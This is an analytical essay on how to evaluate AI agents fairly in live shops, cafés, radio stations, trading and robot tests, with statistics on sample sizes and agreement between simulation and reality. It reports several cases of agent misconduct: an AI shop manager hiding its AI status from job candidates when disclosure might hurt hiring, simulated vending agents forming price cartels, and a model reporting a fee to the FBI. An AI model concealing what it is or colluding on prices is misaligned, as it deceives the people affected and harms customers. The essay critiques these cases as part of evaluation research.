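Andon Labs recognised that real employees, unlike simulated ones, lose something when an agent makes a bad decision. It is the legal employer of everyone at the shop, so the staff are covered by employment law, and it guarantees their wages. In its launch post, quoted by Fortune (2026), the company wrote that "for now" nobody there relies solely on an AI's decisions for a living.

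These protections are substantial, but they did not prevent the employee who was late from losing the job. A contract also doesn't make the work comfortable. One worker found the arrangement sickening but needed a job, according to TIME's report as quoted by InternetUA. Someone in that position can agree to take part in an experiment without feeling free to refuse. Operators could make refusal easier by offering comparable work under a human manager, or by paying anyone who leaves because of the agent for a notice period.

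Job candidates can only agree to work for an AI manager if they know it is an AI. Andon Labs reports that Luna told candidates it was an AI when they asked directly, but did not always mention it first. daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, a summary of the launch post, adds that Luna withheld this when it judged that disclosure would hurt its chances of hiring someone. Concealment may have improved the agent's result. If disclosure is left to the agent, a test can reward a less honest model with better staff. Operators should set the disclosure rule themselves and state in the job advertisement that the manager is an AI and that the shop is a test.

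The same goes for contractors. Claw Times quotes a painter who finished a job for Luna and objected to "their AI experiments that ultimately serve only themselves". Customers at least get a warning. When NBC News visited, a chalkboard outside announced the "First AI run store!!!" The sign attracts people who are curious about AI and may put off people who only want a birthday card, so the shop's sales are a poor guide to what an agent could sell in an ordinary gift shop. Hiding the AI manager would give more natural behaviour, but it would be unfair to people who never chose to take part. A better way to study the sign's effect is to ask customers at the till why they came in.

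Luna can also look at still images from a security camera. After it saw an employee using a phone during a quiet hour, it tightened the phone rules in the handbook, which Petersson said felt "dystopian". Staff should know beforehand what the agent can see, how long it keeps the images and whether they can affect anyone's job. An evaluator may want a complete record of the shop, but has to collect less when that record shows people at work.

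Dismissal needs the strongest safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that the "No Robo Bosses" bill, introduced in California in 2025, proposed human oversight of promotion, discipline and firing. *From Hire to Fire*, a law review article, warns that AI-based firing can lead to wrongful termination claims and stresses the need for human involvement. Andon Labs did have people review Luna's recommendation, but the company had also prompted Luna towards it and stood to gain attention from the first known dismissal by an AI boss. An outside reviewer who could veto the dismissal would protect the employee better and make the episode more credible as evidence.

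The employee should also be able to contest the agent's account before anyone acts on it. Wikipedia's editors won a similar right over ClueBot, a program that undid edits it classified as vandalism. Researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder (2026) studied the weeks of public debate before its approval and found that contributors' objections led the developers to refine its rules, limit its authority and create formal ways to challenge its judgments. An editor can restore a deleted paragraph in seconds, but a shop worker may lose a month's wages before someone finds a mistake in the attendance log, so the appeal has to come before the dismissal takes effect.

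## Can different models be compared on the same live task?

Andon Market's model changed at least once, but not as a test. Andon Labs deliberately replaced the model at its Stockholm café and showed profits from before and after the change on one chart.

The café opened in mid-April 2026, and its agent, Mona, ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Daily Sabah reported in May that sales had passed $5,700, but less than $5,000 remained of a starting budget of more than $21,000.

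Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, blames needless supplies that Mona had ordered: 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, four first-aid kits, 6,000 napkins, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. According to the company's post, which Willison quotes, fresh tomatoes were spoiling too fast, so Mona bought 22.5 kg of canned ones for the sandwiches.

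But such supplies normally cost hundreds of dollars, and more than $16,000 had been spent. Daily Sabah attributes much of the spending to one-time setup costs. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) mentions a $13,000 deposit among Mona's first tasks. If Mona paid it from the budget, the deposit accounts for most of the spending, and the café may get it back.

Bad planning cost money. Mona missed its main wholesaler's deadlines five times and had to place expensive emergency orders through a grocery delivery service. It also sent ten orders to one supplier within 48 hours, which wasted $106 in delivery fees. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs told reporters that Mona forgot old orders once they dropped out of its context window.

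Andon Labs then switched Mona to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. About a month later, co-founder Lukas Petersson said in a talk that the café had lost "6K" under Gemini and that GPT seemed to be doing better. He didn't name the currency. If he meant Swedish kronor, the loss was only about $635.

### Why the profit chart can't rank Gemini and GPT

Gemini managed the café while newspapers were writing about it. The café took in 44,000 kronor (about $4,659) in its first two weeks. One customer paid $952 for 300 coffees to give away through QR codes, and a startup paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. If the sales figure includes both deals, they made up 27% of it. Petersson thinks the publicity added randomness that GPT did not face, but GPT also did not get the extra attention.

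GPT inherited Gemini's purchases and promises. If the accounts record napkins as a cost when the café buys them, Gemini's period is charged for napkins that GPT could use. The QR codes favored Gemini, because its period got the $952, while every coffee claimed after the change uses up beans and milk in GPT's period and brings in nothing. Gemini had also hired the baristas, opened accounts with wholesalers and obtained the permit for outdoor seating. A stocktake on the day of the change could correct for the napkins and the unclaimed coffees, but not for reputation, such as customers who stopped coming because there were no sandwiches, or who came back because Mona had once agreed to a 99% discount.

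The chart also leaves out fixed costs. If these were the same every week, the omission would not affect the difference between the two models, but it would make the café look closer to breaking even than it was. Cumulative profit was still negative after the change, even before subtracting fixed costs. The chart would also not show the savings if a manager negotiated a cheaper internet contract.

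The anecdotes about the two models are also hard to compare, because they involve different customers with different requests. Gemini accepted the request for a 99% discount. GPT turned down an influencer who offered to promote the café to a claimed 17,000 followers in return for something free, though Petersson thought the offer might have been a good deal. Nobody knows how either model would have answered the other's customer.

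### Taking turns in one café

Alternating the models in short periods would spread the effects of launch publicity and seasonal changes more evenly between them. An evaluator could divide 20 weeks into pairs and toss a coin for each pair to decide which model goes first.

The inheritance problem would recur every week. Suppose Gemini spends $300 on stock one week and GPT sells all of it for $600 the next. If the evaluator counts only cash, Gemini loses $300 and GPT makes $600. Valuing unsold stock at cost is fairer, since Gemini then breaks even and GPT makes $300, but GPT still gets the whole profit on goods that Gemini chose.

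Ignoring the first few days of each turn would reduce such effects but discard data. The agents' notes are another difficulty. If both models share them, each benefits from what the other learned, and if they don't, each returns to a café that has changed since it last took notes. The baristas would also have a new manager every week. Short turns hide slow failures. At Andon Market, Luna's neglect of its own attendance rules became obvious only after months.

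### Four radio stations in parallel

Each model can run a separate site, with its own stock, over the same weeks. Andon Labs' internet radio stations come close to this design. According to The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months*, Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok each received the same instructions, $20, and control over music, schedule, finances and dealings with listeners. They also had to find their own sponsors. Because the stations were online, no model had the advantage of a better location, which would be hard to rule out with shops.

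The stations broadcast to almost nobody for months until Andon Labs publicised them on 14 May 2026. Shimabukuro (2026) relays the company's figures from then until 7 July, from which the last column follows:

| Model | Listening hours | Revenue | Revenue per listening hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 11,200 | $2,662 | 24 cents |
| Gemini | 9,700 | $1,948 | 20 cents |
| GPT | 4,300 | $586 | 14 cents |
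| Grok | 2,400 | $505 | 21 cents |

Shimabukuro calls this a rare "apples-to-apples comparison". It is fairer than the café chart, but the lower rankings are uncertain. Grok earned the least but came second in revenue per listening hour. Its total was $81 behind GPT's, less than the $250 a sponsor once offered one of the stations for an advertising slot. Andon Labs also paused Grok's station after its output deteriorated, so its totals may cover less time on air.

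Claude's lead is larger, and its station drew about 36,000 listening sessions (11,200 hours at an average of 18.5 minutes each). But all of them belong to one station with one history. If its agent happened to hit on a good running joke in May, every later session would benefit. More sessions would make the estimate of that station's popularity more precise, but only more Claude stations, each started afresh, would show how much of that popularity was luck.

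Listeners also chose their station, and two of the names, OpenAIR and Grok and Roll Radio, show whose model is speaking. Some people may have tuned in because they liked the company or had read that its DJ was behaving strangely. The stations got different callers, too. One listener talked Gemini into playing a Nazi marching song, and Andon Labs later replayed the request with other models. Someone paid Grok one dollar, and it mentioned this "sponsor" 131 times. Petersson couldn't tell whether people preferred Claude for its music or for the way it talked to them.

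### Six traders in one market

Models that work in one market at the same time face the same events. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on prediction markets, where people buy contracts on future events. A contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a trader who buys at 20 cents and is right makes 80 cents before fees. The test was live, with real money and counterparties, but it involved no physical work such as stocking shelves, and the agents had no staff or customers to deal with.

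The models traded on an exchange called Kalshi for 57 days, from 12 January to 9 March 2026. On 9 February, they also began trading on a second exchange, Polymarket. On Kalshi, they all chose from the same 29 series of markets, but on Polymarket they could search the whole exchange.

| Model | Kalshi, 57 days | Polymarket, last four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | −16.0% | −0.09% |
| Grok 4.20 (a test version) | −20.0% | −1.85% |
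| GPT-5.2 | −20.5% | −0.42% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −25.9% | −2.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.5% | −1.81% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −30.8% | 0.00% |

Grok 4.1 Fast finished last on Kalshi and first on Polymarket, where it never traded. The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.14, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. Without Grok it rises to 0.5, but five models are too few to support a firm conclusion. A ranking from one venue is therefore weak evidence about another, even when both involve the same kind of task. Any live test should also include an account that does nothing, which would have beaten all six models on Kalshi.

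The size of the losses also depended on the venue. Zhang and colleagues report average returns of −22.6% on Kalshi and −1.1% on Polymarket over the same four weeks. The Kalshi figure is hard to reconcile with their other numbers, because the Kalshi accounts were already down 13.8% on average by 14 February and ended down 24.0%. But even after 14 February, they lost about 12% of their remaining money, far more than on Polymarket. The researchers can't tell whether the models chose better markets on Polymarket or just got better prices there.

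A test's end date also affects its results. On 6 February, Grok 4.20 was up 15.5%, and an evaluator who stopped then would have concluded that it traded profitably. By 14 February it was down 4.4% but still in first place, and by March GLM-4.7 had overtaken it. The final ranking includes the early losses, so it makes the order look more stable than it was. After 14 February, the two models that had been worst until then lost the least. Grok 4.1 Fast lost about 5% of its remaining money and Gemini 3 Pro lost 7%. Claude and Grok 4.20, which had been among the best, lost about 20% and 16%.

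Zhang and colleagues attribute the spread in the models' final results to differences in skill and discipline, not luck. They have some evidence for this. Grok 4.1 Fast, which finished last, also had the lowest share of profitable contracts among those held to the end, at 15.4%. But between 71% and 97% of each model's settled positions were bets on the weather, so most of the evidence comes from forecasts for one winter. Bets like these can also fail together, as several of Grok 4.20's related positions did on 11 February, when it lost 9% in a single session.

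In a small market, the models would also affect one another. The six accounts were small compared with Kalshi's markets, so one model's trades hardly changed the prices for the rest. Six kiosks on one street would compete for the same customers, so each model's score would depend on which models ran the other five. In Vending-Bench Arena, a version of Andon Labs' simulation in which agents run competing vending machines, the agents often form price cartels. A kiosk manager could likewise score well because its rivals agreed to keep prices high.

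### Blind paired trials with robots

Researchers can compare robotics models fairly without identical setups in every laboratory. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) compared seven policies, models that turn camera images and an instruction into robot arm movements. Evaluators at seven institutions could choose any task and arrange the scene as they liked. A central server picked two policies at random without identifying them, and the evaluator ran them one after the other from closely matched starting positions. The evaluator then scored each policy's progress from 0 to 100, named the better one and explained the choice.

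The evaluators made 612 such comparisons. To combine them into one ranking, Atreya and colleagues started from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each policy an ability score and assumes that

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(A's score − B's score))

If A's score is one point above B's, A wins 73% of the time. If B is also one point above C, A should beat C 88% of the time, even if the two have never been compared directly. The researchers then extended the model to account for differences in task difficulty, because an evaluator can't learn which of two policies is better from a task that both always fail.

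To check the ranking from RoboArena's paired trials, evaluators tried all seven policies on every task, 4,284 attempts in all. The paired-trial ranking matched the full results more closely than did the ranking from a standard evaluation with 17 fixed tasks and 44 attempts per policy. About 100 paired comparisons were enough for a good ranking. The check favours RoboArena somewhat, because the full results came from the same tasks as the paired trials, while the standard evaluation used different ones. Still, it suggests that testing on many varied tasks can rank general-purpose robots better than testing on a few carefully standardised ones, as long as both policies in each pair face the same conditions.

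All of these trials used one type of robot arm, and the freedom to choose tasks makes it hard to study a single factor, such as the camera angle. *RoboColosseum* (2026), a later project, points out both limits. It can also direct trials towards pairs of models whose order is still uncertain, so that evaluators spend less time on pairs with an obvious winner.

A shop test could copy the blinding. Customers and staff should know that an AI is in charge, but they don't need to know which company made it. Random assignment would also be easy to copy. Giving each model the same starting conditions is harder, because an evaluator can put a cup back on the table within seconds but can't make customers forget last month's prices. The nearest equivalent for shops is to find pairs with similar sales, rent and customers, then toss a coin to decide which model runs which shop.

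### How many weeks would a fair test take?

Suppose a shop's weekly profit varies with a standard deviation of $400, and one model really earns $150 a week more than another. An evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if the models are equally good. Those two choices give the numbers 0.84 and 1.96 in the standard formula:

shop-weeks per model = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (400 ÷ 150)² ≈ 112

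One shop per model would need more than two years, and ten shops per model would need about eleven weeks.

Pairing similar shops helps because much of the variation affects both. If rain or a public holiday reduces sales in both shops, the difference between them hardly changes. With a correlation of 0.7 between the paired shops' profits, the standard deviation of the difference is 400 × √(2 × (1 − 0.7)), or about $310. The number of paired weeks is then

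(1.96 + 0.84)² × (310 ÷ 150)² ≈ 34

so each model needs 34 shop-weeks instead of 112. Smaller differences take much longer to detect:

| True difference per week | Shop-weeks per model without pairing | Paired weeks at a correlation of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| $300 | 28 | 9 |
| $150 | 112 | 34 |
| $75 | 447 | 134 |

These figures apply only if the weeks are independent, but a bad order or an unhappy regular customer can affect a month of sales. If the difference between two paired shops had a correlation of 0.5 from one week to the next, and that correlation faded steadily over longer gaps, the evaluator would need about three times as many weeks, or roughly 100 instead of 34.

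A longer test does not average out a fixed difference between shops. If one shop of a pair is on a better corner and earns $150 a week more under any manager, after 34 weeks the effect of its location will look convincingly like a difference between the models. Using several pairs of shops and assigning the models at random reduces this risk. Swapping the managers halfway would also help, but it would bring back the problem of inherited stock.

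If the café's weekly profit had the same $400 spread, a test that ran each model for four weeks could reliably detect only a difference of at least about $790 a week. That is a third of the café's average weekly sales in its first two weeks, so a month under GPT was probably far too short to tell the models apart, even without the other problems.

Ranking many models takes much more data. Six models require 15 comparisons, and an evaluator who wants to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5% has to be stricter about each one. With the simplest correction, the requirement without pairing rises from 112 to about 203 shop-weeks per model. The total for six models is 1,218 shop-weeks, or about 23 years of trading for a single shop. The evaluator also has to fix the end date in advance, because checking profits every week and stopping as soon as one model is clearly ahead will produce false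 winners far more than 5% of the time.

### The same harness for every model?

Even in identical shops, two models can have unequal chances if the harness suits one of them better. Andon Labs' founders told Latent Space that they don't tune Vending-Bench's simple harness for each model because they would have to decide how long to spend on each one, and they wouldn't know when they had found the best version. They admitted that a shared harness can still be unfair, since its long instructions might favour one model for reasons no human would notice.

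Zhang and colleagues also gave all their models the same instructions, which they revised after seeing the agents fail. They concede that instructions written for a particular model might improve its results. Revising shared instructions can also make them less neutral, because if most of the failures that prompt a revision come from one model, the new wording may help that model most.

The right choice depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A café owner who wants to replace the model in software that already works needs a comparison in that software. A developer who will spend months adapting the software to whichever model wins needs to know how well each can do after tuning. Both comparisons can be accurate and still have different winners. In an invented example, Gemini earns $500 a week in a simple harness and $600 in a tuned one, while GPT earns $450 and $700, so Gemini wins with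 the simple harness and GPT with the tuned one.

A better harness can also look like a better model, as in the second phase of Project Vend. Showing Mona a list each morning of everything on order might have prevented the ten orders in 48 hours, even with the same model.

One compromise is to give every model the same amount of tuning, for example 20 hours of an engineer's time and a fixed number of practice runs in a simulator. The evaluator would then freeze the harnesses before the shops open and report results for both the simple harness and the tuned one. Latent Space's hosts suggested letting each model read its own transcripts and rewrite its own instructions. The founders liked the idea because it might remove some human bias, but in their experience models were still bad at judging which tools they needed and built complicated inventory systems they didn't need. Such a test would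 also partly measure how well a model designs software, which is a useful skill but a different one from running a café.

A harness tuned for one version of a model can also put the next version at a disadvantage. One of the hosts said that Claude Opus 4.7 had disappointed some users who kept their 4.6 harness, and that the new version reportedly needed different instructions.

### When a model changes or disappears during the test

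A live comparison that needs two years of trading will outlast the models in it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was already on the Vending-Bench leaderboard by November 2026, though GPT-5.5 had taken over the café only that year. Developers can also update a model without changing its name, so evaluators should use a fixed, dated version where the developer offers one, and record the version with every day's results. An open model running on the evaluator's own computers avoids the problem because nobody else can change or withdraw it.

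Governments can remove a model too. In the summer of 2026, US export controls temporarily restricted Anthropic's latest models. Evans (2026) wrote in a 5 July newsletter that the government had lifted the controls, but that a new OpenAI model was still under some kind of restriction. A shop that depended on one of these models would have had to close or replace it.

How to handle the missing weeks depends on why they are missing. The evaluator can leave out weeks lost to export controls, along with the same weeks at the paired shop, because the controls have nothing to do with how well an agent runs a shop. Grok's radio station, however, went off the air because its output had become so bad, so leaving out that time would improve Grok's average by removing its worst failure. The evaluator should decide before the test how to score a shutdown that the agent caused, for instance as zero revenue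 with the running costs still charged.

A replacement model should have a separate record from its predecessor's. It also needs an older model working beside it, or nobody can tell whether it is better or just had a good month. Zhang and colleagues added four newer models in March, but only for three days and with simulated money. Their trades always went through, while the exchange often rejected the live models' orders because nobody wanted to take the other side. GPT-5.4 gained 1.22% on Kalshi, and the researchers rightly warn against comparing that with GPT-5.2's loss of 20.5%. Running both versions with real money for the same few months would be a fair test, although an even newer model would probably be released before it ended.

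## Do scores from simulation predict results in the physical world?

Ranking six models in real shops could take about 23 years of trading, while a simulator can rank them within days. But a simulated ranking helps a shop owner only if it also holds in a real shop.

When evaluators say that a simulation predicts reality, they can mean three things. The scores may match, so that an agent that makes $500 a week in simulation also makes about $500 a week in a real shop. The models may rank in the same order, even if every simulated score is too high. Or the agents may fail in the same ways, for example by ordering stock that is already on its way.

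A simulation can correctly predict agents' scores, their ranking, or their failures without predicting the other two. If simulated customers all buy twice as much as real ones, the profits will be far too high, but the best agent may still come first. A simulator can also produce a realistic average by luck, as in the τ-bench study where errors in opposite directions cancelled out. An owner planning a budget needs accurate scores, while one choosing a model only needs the right order. A developer fixing an agent needs to see the failures it would have in a real shop.

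### Measures of agreement

Suppose evaluators give three robots the same task in a simulator and in a real room. In this invented example, the figures are the share of attempts that succeed:

| Robot | Simulation | Real room |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The simulator is off by 0.10 for A and C and by 0.15 for B. These errors nearly cancel out in the averages, which are 0.48 in simulation and 0.47 in the room, so comparing only the averages would make the simulator look almost perfect.

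To check whether higher simulated scores go with higher real ones, researchers usually calculate the Pearson correlation. They take each robot's distance from the average in each setting and compute

correlation = sum of (simulated distance × real distance) ÷ √(sum of squared simulated distances × sum of squared real distances)

The result is 1 if the pairs of scores lie exactly on a rising straight line, 0 if they have no straight-line relationship, and −1 if they lie exactly on a falling one. Here it is 0.0383 ÷ 0.0578, or about 0.66. Scores can correlate highly without matching. If three robots succeed in 40%, 60% and 80% of simulated attempts but 10%, 20% and 30% of real ones, the correlation is exactly 1.

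The correlation also doesn't show how much a buyer would lose by trusting the simulator's ranking. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, proposed another measure for this, the mean maximum rank violation. For each robot, they look at the pairs that the simulation puts in the wrong order and take the largest real-world gap among them, or zero if there are no such pairs. They then average these gaps over all the robots, so a lower result is better. In the example, the simulator puts A ahead of B, but B does better in the real room by 0.20. The largest gap is therefore 0.20 for A, 0.20 for B and zero for C, which gives

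(0.20 + 0.20 + 0) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.13

An ordinary rank correlation, such as Spearman's, compares only the two orders. If A had succeeded in 48% of real attempts instead of 30%, the simulator would still have swapped A and B, and Spearman's correlation would still be 0.5. But choosing A over B would lower the buyer's success rate by only two percentage points, and the rank violation would drop to about 0.013.

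Both measures that Li and colleagues use depend on which robots the evaluators choose. When all the robots do about equally well in reality, a few lucky attempts can change the Pearson correlation drastically. The rank violation cannot exceed the largest real gap in performance between two robots, so even a simulator that ranked these robots at random would get a good result. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) reports Pearson, Spearman and the rank violation together because each detects a different kind of mistake.

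When researchers have only a few systems to compare, they sometimes combine results from several tasks. *H2RBench* (2026), a benchmark for robots that learn partly from human demonstrations, has only four methods per task, so it calculates the correlation between simulated and real results over 16 combinations of method and task. This can hide wrong rankings. Suppose that at an easy task, method A succeeds in 80% of simulated attempts and 90% of real ones, while method B succeeds in 90% of simulated attempts and 80% of real ones. At a hard task, A succeeds in 10% of simulated attempts and 20% of real ones, while B succeeds in 20% and 10%. The simulation ranks the methods in the wrong order on both tasks, yet the combined correlation is 0.96, mostly because one task is harder. H2RBench also reports the rank violation within tasks, which would reveal the problem.

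### SIMPLER: the same robot policies in both settings

Robotics laboratories can test a robot policy on the same task in a simulator and on a real table. Li and colleagues did this with SIMPLER, a set of simulated tests for two widely used robots. All the policies were trained on recordings of real robots, so the simulator was needed only for testing.

Li and colleagues wanted a simulation just realistic enough that policies which do better on the real robot also do better in the simulator, not an exact copy of the laboratory. To make the robot move correctly, they sent recorded commands to the simulated arm and adjusted its stiffness and damping until it followed the path of the real one. Before this adjustment, the simulated gripper missed a Coke can that the real gripper had picked up. To make the scene look right, they put a photograph of the real background behind the simulated objects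 and covered the objects with textures taken from photographs.

One study compared six policies on picking up a can, moving one object near another, and opening or closing a drawer. The Pearson correlation between simulated and real success averaged 0.924, and the rank violation averaged 0.056. A simpler check, which measures how closely a policy reproduces recorded movements left out of its training, predicted real success much less well, with a correlation of 0.308 and a rank violation of 0.375.

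These are good results, but the choice of policies made them easier to achieve. Three of the six policies were the same model, RT-1, at the beginning of its training, 15% of the way through and at the end. Any useful simulator should distinguish a barely trained policy from a fully trained one. A buyer more often has to choose between two finished products, which is harder.

Making only part of a simulation look more realistic can make it worse at predicting real results. In a smaller comparison of three policies on the drawer tasks, the rank violation was 0.087 with no visual corrections. It rose to 0.142 when the background and the drawer looked real but the robot's arm did not, and fell to 0.050 when all three did. Li and colleagues suspect that the mismatched parts interfered with the policies.

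SIMPLER also provides some of the clearest evidence that a simulator can reproduce failures. On the real robot, unfamiliar patterned tables reduced the success of two RT-1 policies by an average of 25%, and unfamiliar plain colours reduced it by 4%. The simulated reductions were 24% and 2%. The researchers then used the simulator to predict how two other policies, Octo-Base and RT-1-X, would respond to a change in the real arm's appearance, which they had not yet tested. In simulation, Octo-Base failed every attempt when the arm had the wrong colours but succeeded in 29.3% of attempts with one of the corrected versions, while RT-1-X was less sensitive. When the researchers wrapped the real arm in gift paper, Octo-Base's performance again dropped more.

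A simulator whose scores correlate well with real results on average can still be badly wrong about one policy. *AutoEval* (2025) describes a policy called Open-π₀ that did very poorly at putting an aubergine in a simulated sink but had a high success rate on the real robot. AutoEval avoids this problem by automating trials on real robots, which reduces the time human evaluators spend by more than 99%. RoboArena also uses real robots, ranking policies through blind trials.

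### RobotAgentBench: a home and its simulated copy

The policies tested in SIMPLER follow instructions such as "pick up the can". In *RobotAgentBench*, Mao, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested systems that also have to work out what needs doing. They photographed and measured a room in a real home, rebuilt it in a simulator and rearranged the copy into 50 layouts. Their robot, an AgiBot G1, has two arms and a wheeled base.

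The benchmark has 18 short tasks, such as making coffee or hanging a cap on a rack, and eight longer ones, such as replacing a tablecloth. Other tests measure specific abilities. In one, the robot has to find the objects that need attention without a list. In another, it has to choose the right drink from a description of someone's preferences. Some attempts begin just after the robot has failed to grasp something, and in others a human hand pushes the coffee machine aside while the robot is pouring in beans. The benchmark also has four open-ended scenarios, including preparing dinner and getting ready for guests. Most scores include partial credit for progress.

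Mao and colleagues ran three systems on a matched set of tasks in the simulator and in the real home, with 30 attempts per task in each setting. InternVLA-A1.5 and OpenWAM-Alpha are policies trained on robot demonstrations. Codex, a coding agent running on GPT-6 Astra, writes and runs programs that move the robot. The scores, out of 100, changed as follows from simulation to the real home:

| | InternVLA-A1.5 | OpenWAM-Alpha | Codex |
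|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 11.8 → 10.7 | 14.5 → 10.0 | 35.8 → 33.0 |
| Finding what needs doing | 1.2 → 1.7 | 0.8 → 0.0 | 38.4 → 33.3 |
| Choosing the right object | 12.5 → 10.0 | 12.5 → 15.0 | 45.8 → 44.2 |
| Recovering from a failure | 20.8 → 15.0 | 5.5 → 5.3 | 24.1 → 25.0 |
| Coping with disturbances | 42.7 → 30.0 | 9.2 → 10.5 | 26.8 → 24.0 |
| **Average of the five** | 17.8 → 13.5 | 8.5 → 8.2 | 34.2 → 31.9 |
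| Open-ended scenarios | 1.4 → 1.0 | 2.4 → 0.0 | 8.7 → 6.0 |

Codex's average score fell only about 7%, from 34.2 to 31.9. Its score in the open-ended scenarios fell 31%, but it was already very low. Some of the smaller changes may be due to chance. If the matched set included all four tasks about choosing the right object, Codex's fall from 45.8% to 44.2% is a difference of two attempts out of 120.

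The three systems finished in the same order in both settings, and their average scores have a Pearson correlation of about 0.99. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because three systems can finish in only six orders, so a simulator that ranked them at random would match the real order one time in six. With five systems, the chance would be one in 120. Codex was also so far ahead that any reasonable simulator would have put it first, leaving only the order of the two trained policies in doubt.

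The simulator did not predict particularly well which policy would do better in the real home. It ranked OpenWAM-Alpha above InternVLA-A1.5 on household tasks and in the open-ended scenarios, but InternVLA did better on both in the real home. Choosing OpenWAM-Alpha for household tasks would have lowered the real-home score by only 0.7 points. Even where the order held, the size of a lead could change a lot. InternVLA handled disturbances better than Codex in both simulation and the real home, but its lead shrank from 15.9 points in simulation to 6.0 in the home.

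Mao and colleagues built the simulator from the same home they used for the real trials, and adjusted its objects and physics until recorded demonstrations worked the same way in both. Most simulators would not be matched this closely to the place where the robot is tested, so the small drop in Codex's score doesn't show how well a generic simulated kitchen would predict results in a home it wasn't modeled on.

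On the full simulated benchmark, Google's Antigravity CLI with Gemini 4 Argon averaged 39.7, Claude Code with Opus 5.5 33.3, and Codex 31.0. Only Codex was used in the real home, so the real trials don't test this ranking and would be little help to a buyer choosing a coding agent.

The evidence about failures is also incomplete. Mao and colleagues classified the execution problems of the three coding agents in the open-ended scenarios. Of these problems, 82.1% were movements that the robot could not make or that fell short of their target, and 15.3% were errors in code or in calls to the robot's controls. To find out whether the simulator reproduces the failures that happen in the physical world, an evaluator would need to classify one agent's failures in the same way in both settings.

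### Butter-Bench: a language model in charge of a simple robot

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could direct a robot, using a physical robot instead of a simulator. Andon Labs gave each model control of a TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot with a camera, a laser scanner and a tray but no arms.

Companies such as Figure and Google DeepMind use a language model to plan what a robot does and a separate model to control its joints. Because the TurtleBot has no joints to control, Butter-Bench can test the planning alone. Its harness extends the one in Vending-Bench. The language model can drive a set distance, turn, take a photograph, look at a map, go to a point on it, return to the charger, wait, or message people on Slack.

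Six models attempted each of six tasks five times. Three people then used a web page to steer the same robot. They had the same tools as the models and did not know the tasks or the layout in advance.

| Task | Successful attempts, all six models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Find the packages left near the exit | 19 of 30 | 100% |
| Work out which package probably contains the butter | 13 of 30 | 100% |
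| Notice that the person waiting for the butter has moved | 0 of 30 | 100% |
| Wait until that person has taken the butter | 3 of 30 | 67% |
| Plan a long route in steps of at most four metres | 6 of 30 | 100% |
| Do the whole delivery within 15 minutes | 8 of 30 | 100% |

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded in 40% of its attempts, while people succeeded in 95% of theirs. That gap is too large to be luck. Chance could easily explain the order of the leading models, though, because Gemini succeeded 12 times out of 30, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded 11 times and GPT-5 nine times.

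Many of the failures involved people. No model noticed that the person had moved, although the robot's camera could show the empty spot. Grok 4 announced that the butter had arrived, then left for its charger six seconds later, before anyone could take the butter off the tray. One of the three human operators also failed this task, and Sharrock and colleagues admit that even people found their messaging system difficult.

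Other failures came from poor vision and steering. Claude Opus 4.1 correctly suspected that the butter was in a grocery bag and tried to get a closer look, but it turned too far several times, decided it was lost and gave up without answering. The test counts this as a failure, the same as a confident wrong answer, although checking first is usually sensible. During testing, a model noticed some stairs and drove the robot closer to photograph them as a warning, and the robot went over the edge.

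A live test in a real building can also overstate an agent's ability. Claude Opus 4.1 did best at planning a long route, with three successes out of five, but Sharrock and colleagues attribute this to luck. The models kept choosing points in a straight line towards the kitchen, ignoring the walls. After enough failed attempts, the robot had drifted around a corner and was close enough to reach the kitchen in one move. This would have been hard to spot from the score alone.

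Training for physical tasks brought no visible benefit. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained to reason about space and physical actions ("embodied reasoning"), succeeded in 27% of attempts, while the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 40%. The specialised model often asked unnecessary questions, which caused three of its five failures in the full delivery. But its lower score doesn't show that the training made it worse. The difference is only four attempts out of 30, and the model responded about as fast as Gemini 2.5 Flash, so Google may have built it from a smaller model than Pro.

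Petersson told Latent Space that Andon Labs used a real robot because a simulated environment would have been too clean for a test in which the robot has to find its way using its own photographs. According to the paper, simulations also don't capture social interactions. The tasks are household ones, but the robot's instructions describe it as the office manager at Andon Labs, and the rooms included people's desks.

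The argument is plausible, but Butter-Bench can't prove it because Sharrock and colleagues did not also run the tasks in simulation. A simulator might have missed the accident on the stairs, but even a text-only test with a simulated colleague could probably detect the mistake of leaving before someone has taken the butter.

One kind of failure appeared both in simulation and on the robot. While the team was setting up Butter-Bench, the robot's charging dock broke and its battery ran low. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, repeatedly told to return to the dock, wrote pages about an existential crisis and a musical about its docking problems. In simulation, the same model had reported its vending machine's daily fee to the FBI. In both cases, it faced an instruction or problem it could do nothing about and kept receiving the same message. Claude Sonnet 4 reacted to the broken dock by using more capital letters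 and emojis after each attempt, but it did not break down in this way. The simulated breakdown was therefore a useful warning about Claude 3.5 Sonnet but did not reliably predict how its successor would behave.

The Butter-Bench scores date from October 2025, and robot control has changed a great deal since then. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (Dong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5 have controlled robots directly with low-level commands, without a separate model to control the joints. The models' ability to handle objects still lags behind their other skills. The 40% score is therefore a poor guide to what current models could do with the same robot.

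### RehearsalBench: forecasts for simulated and real organisations

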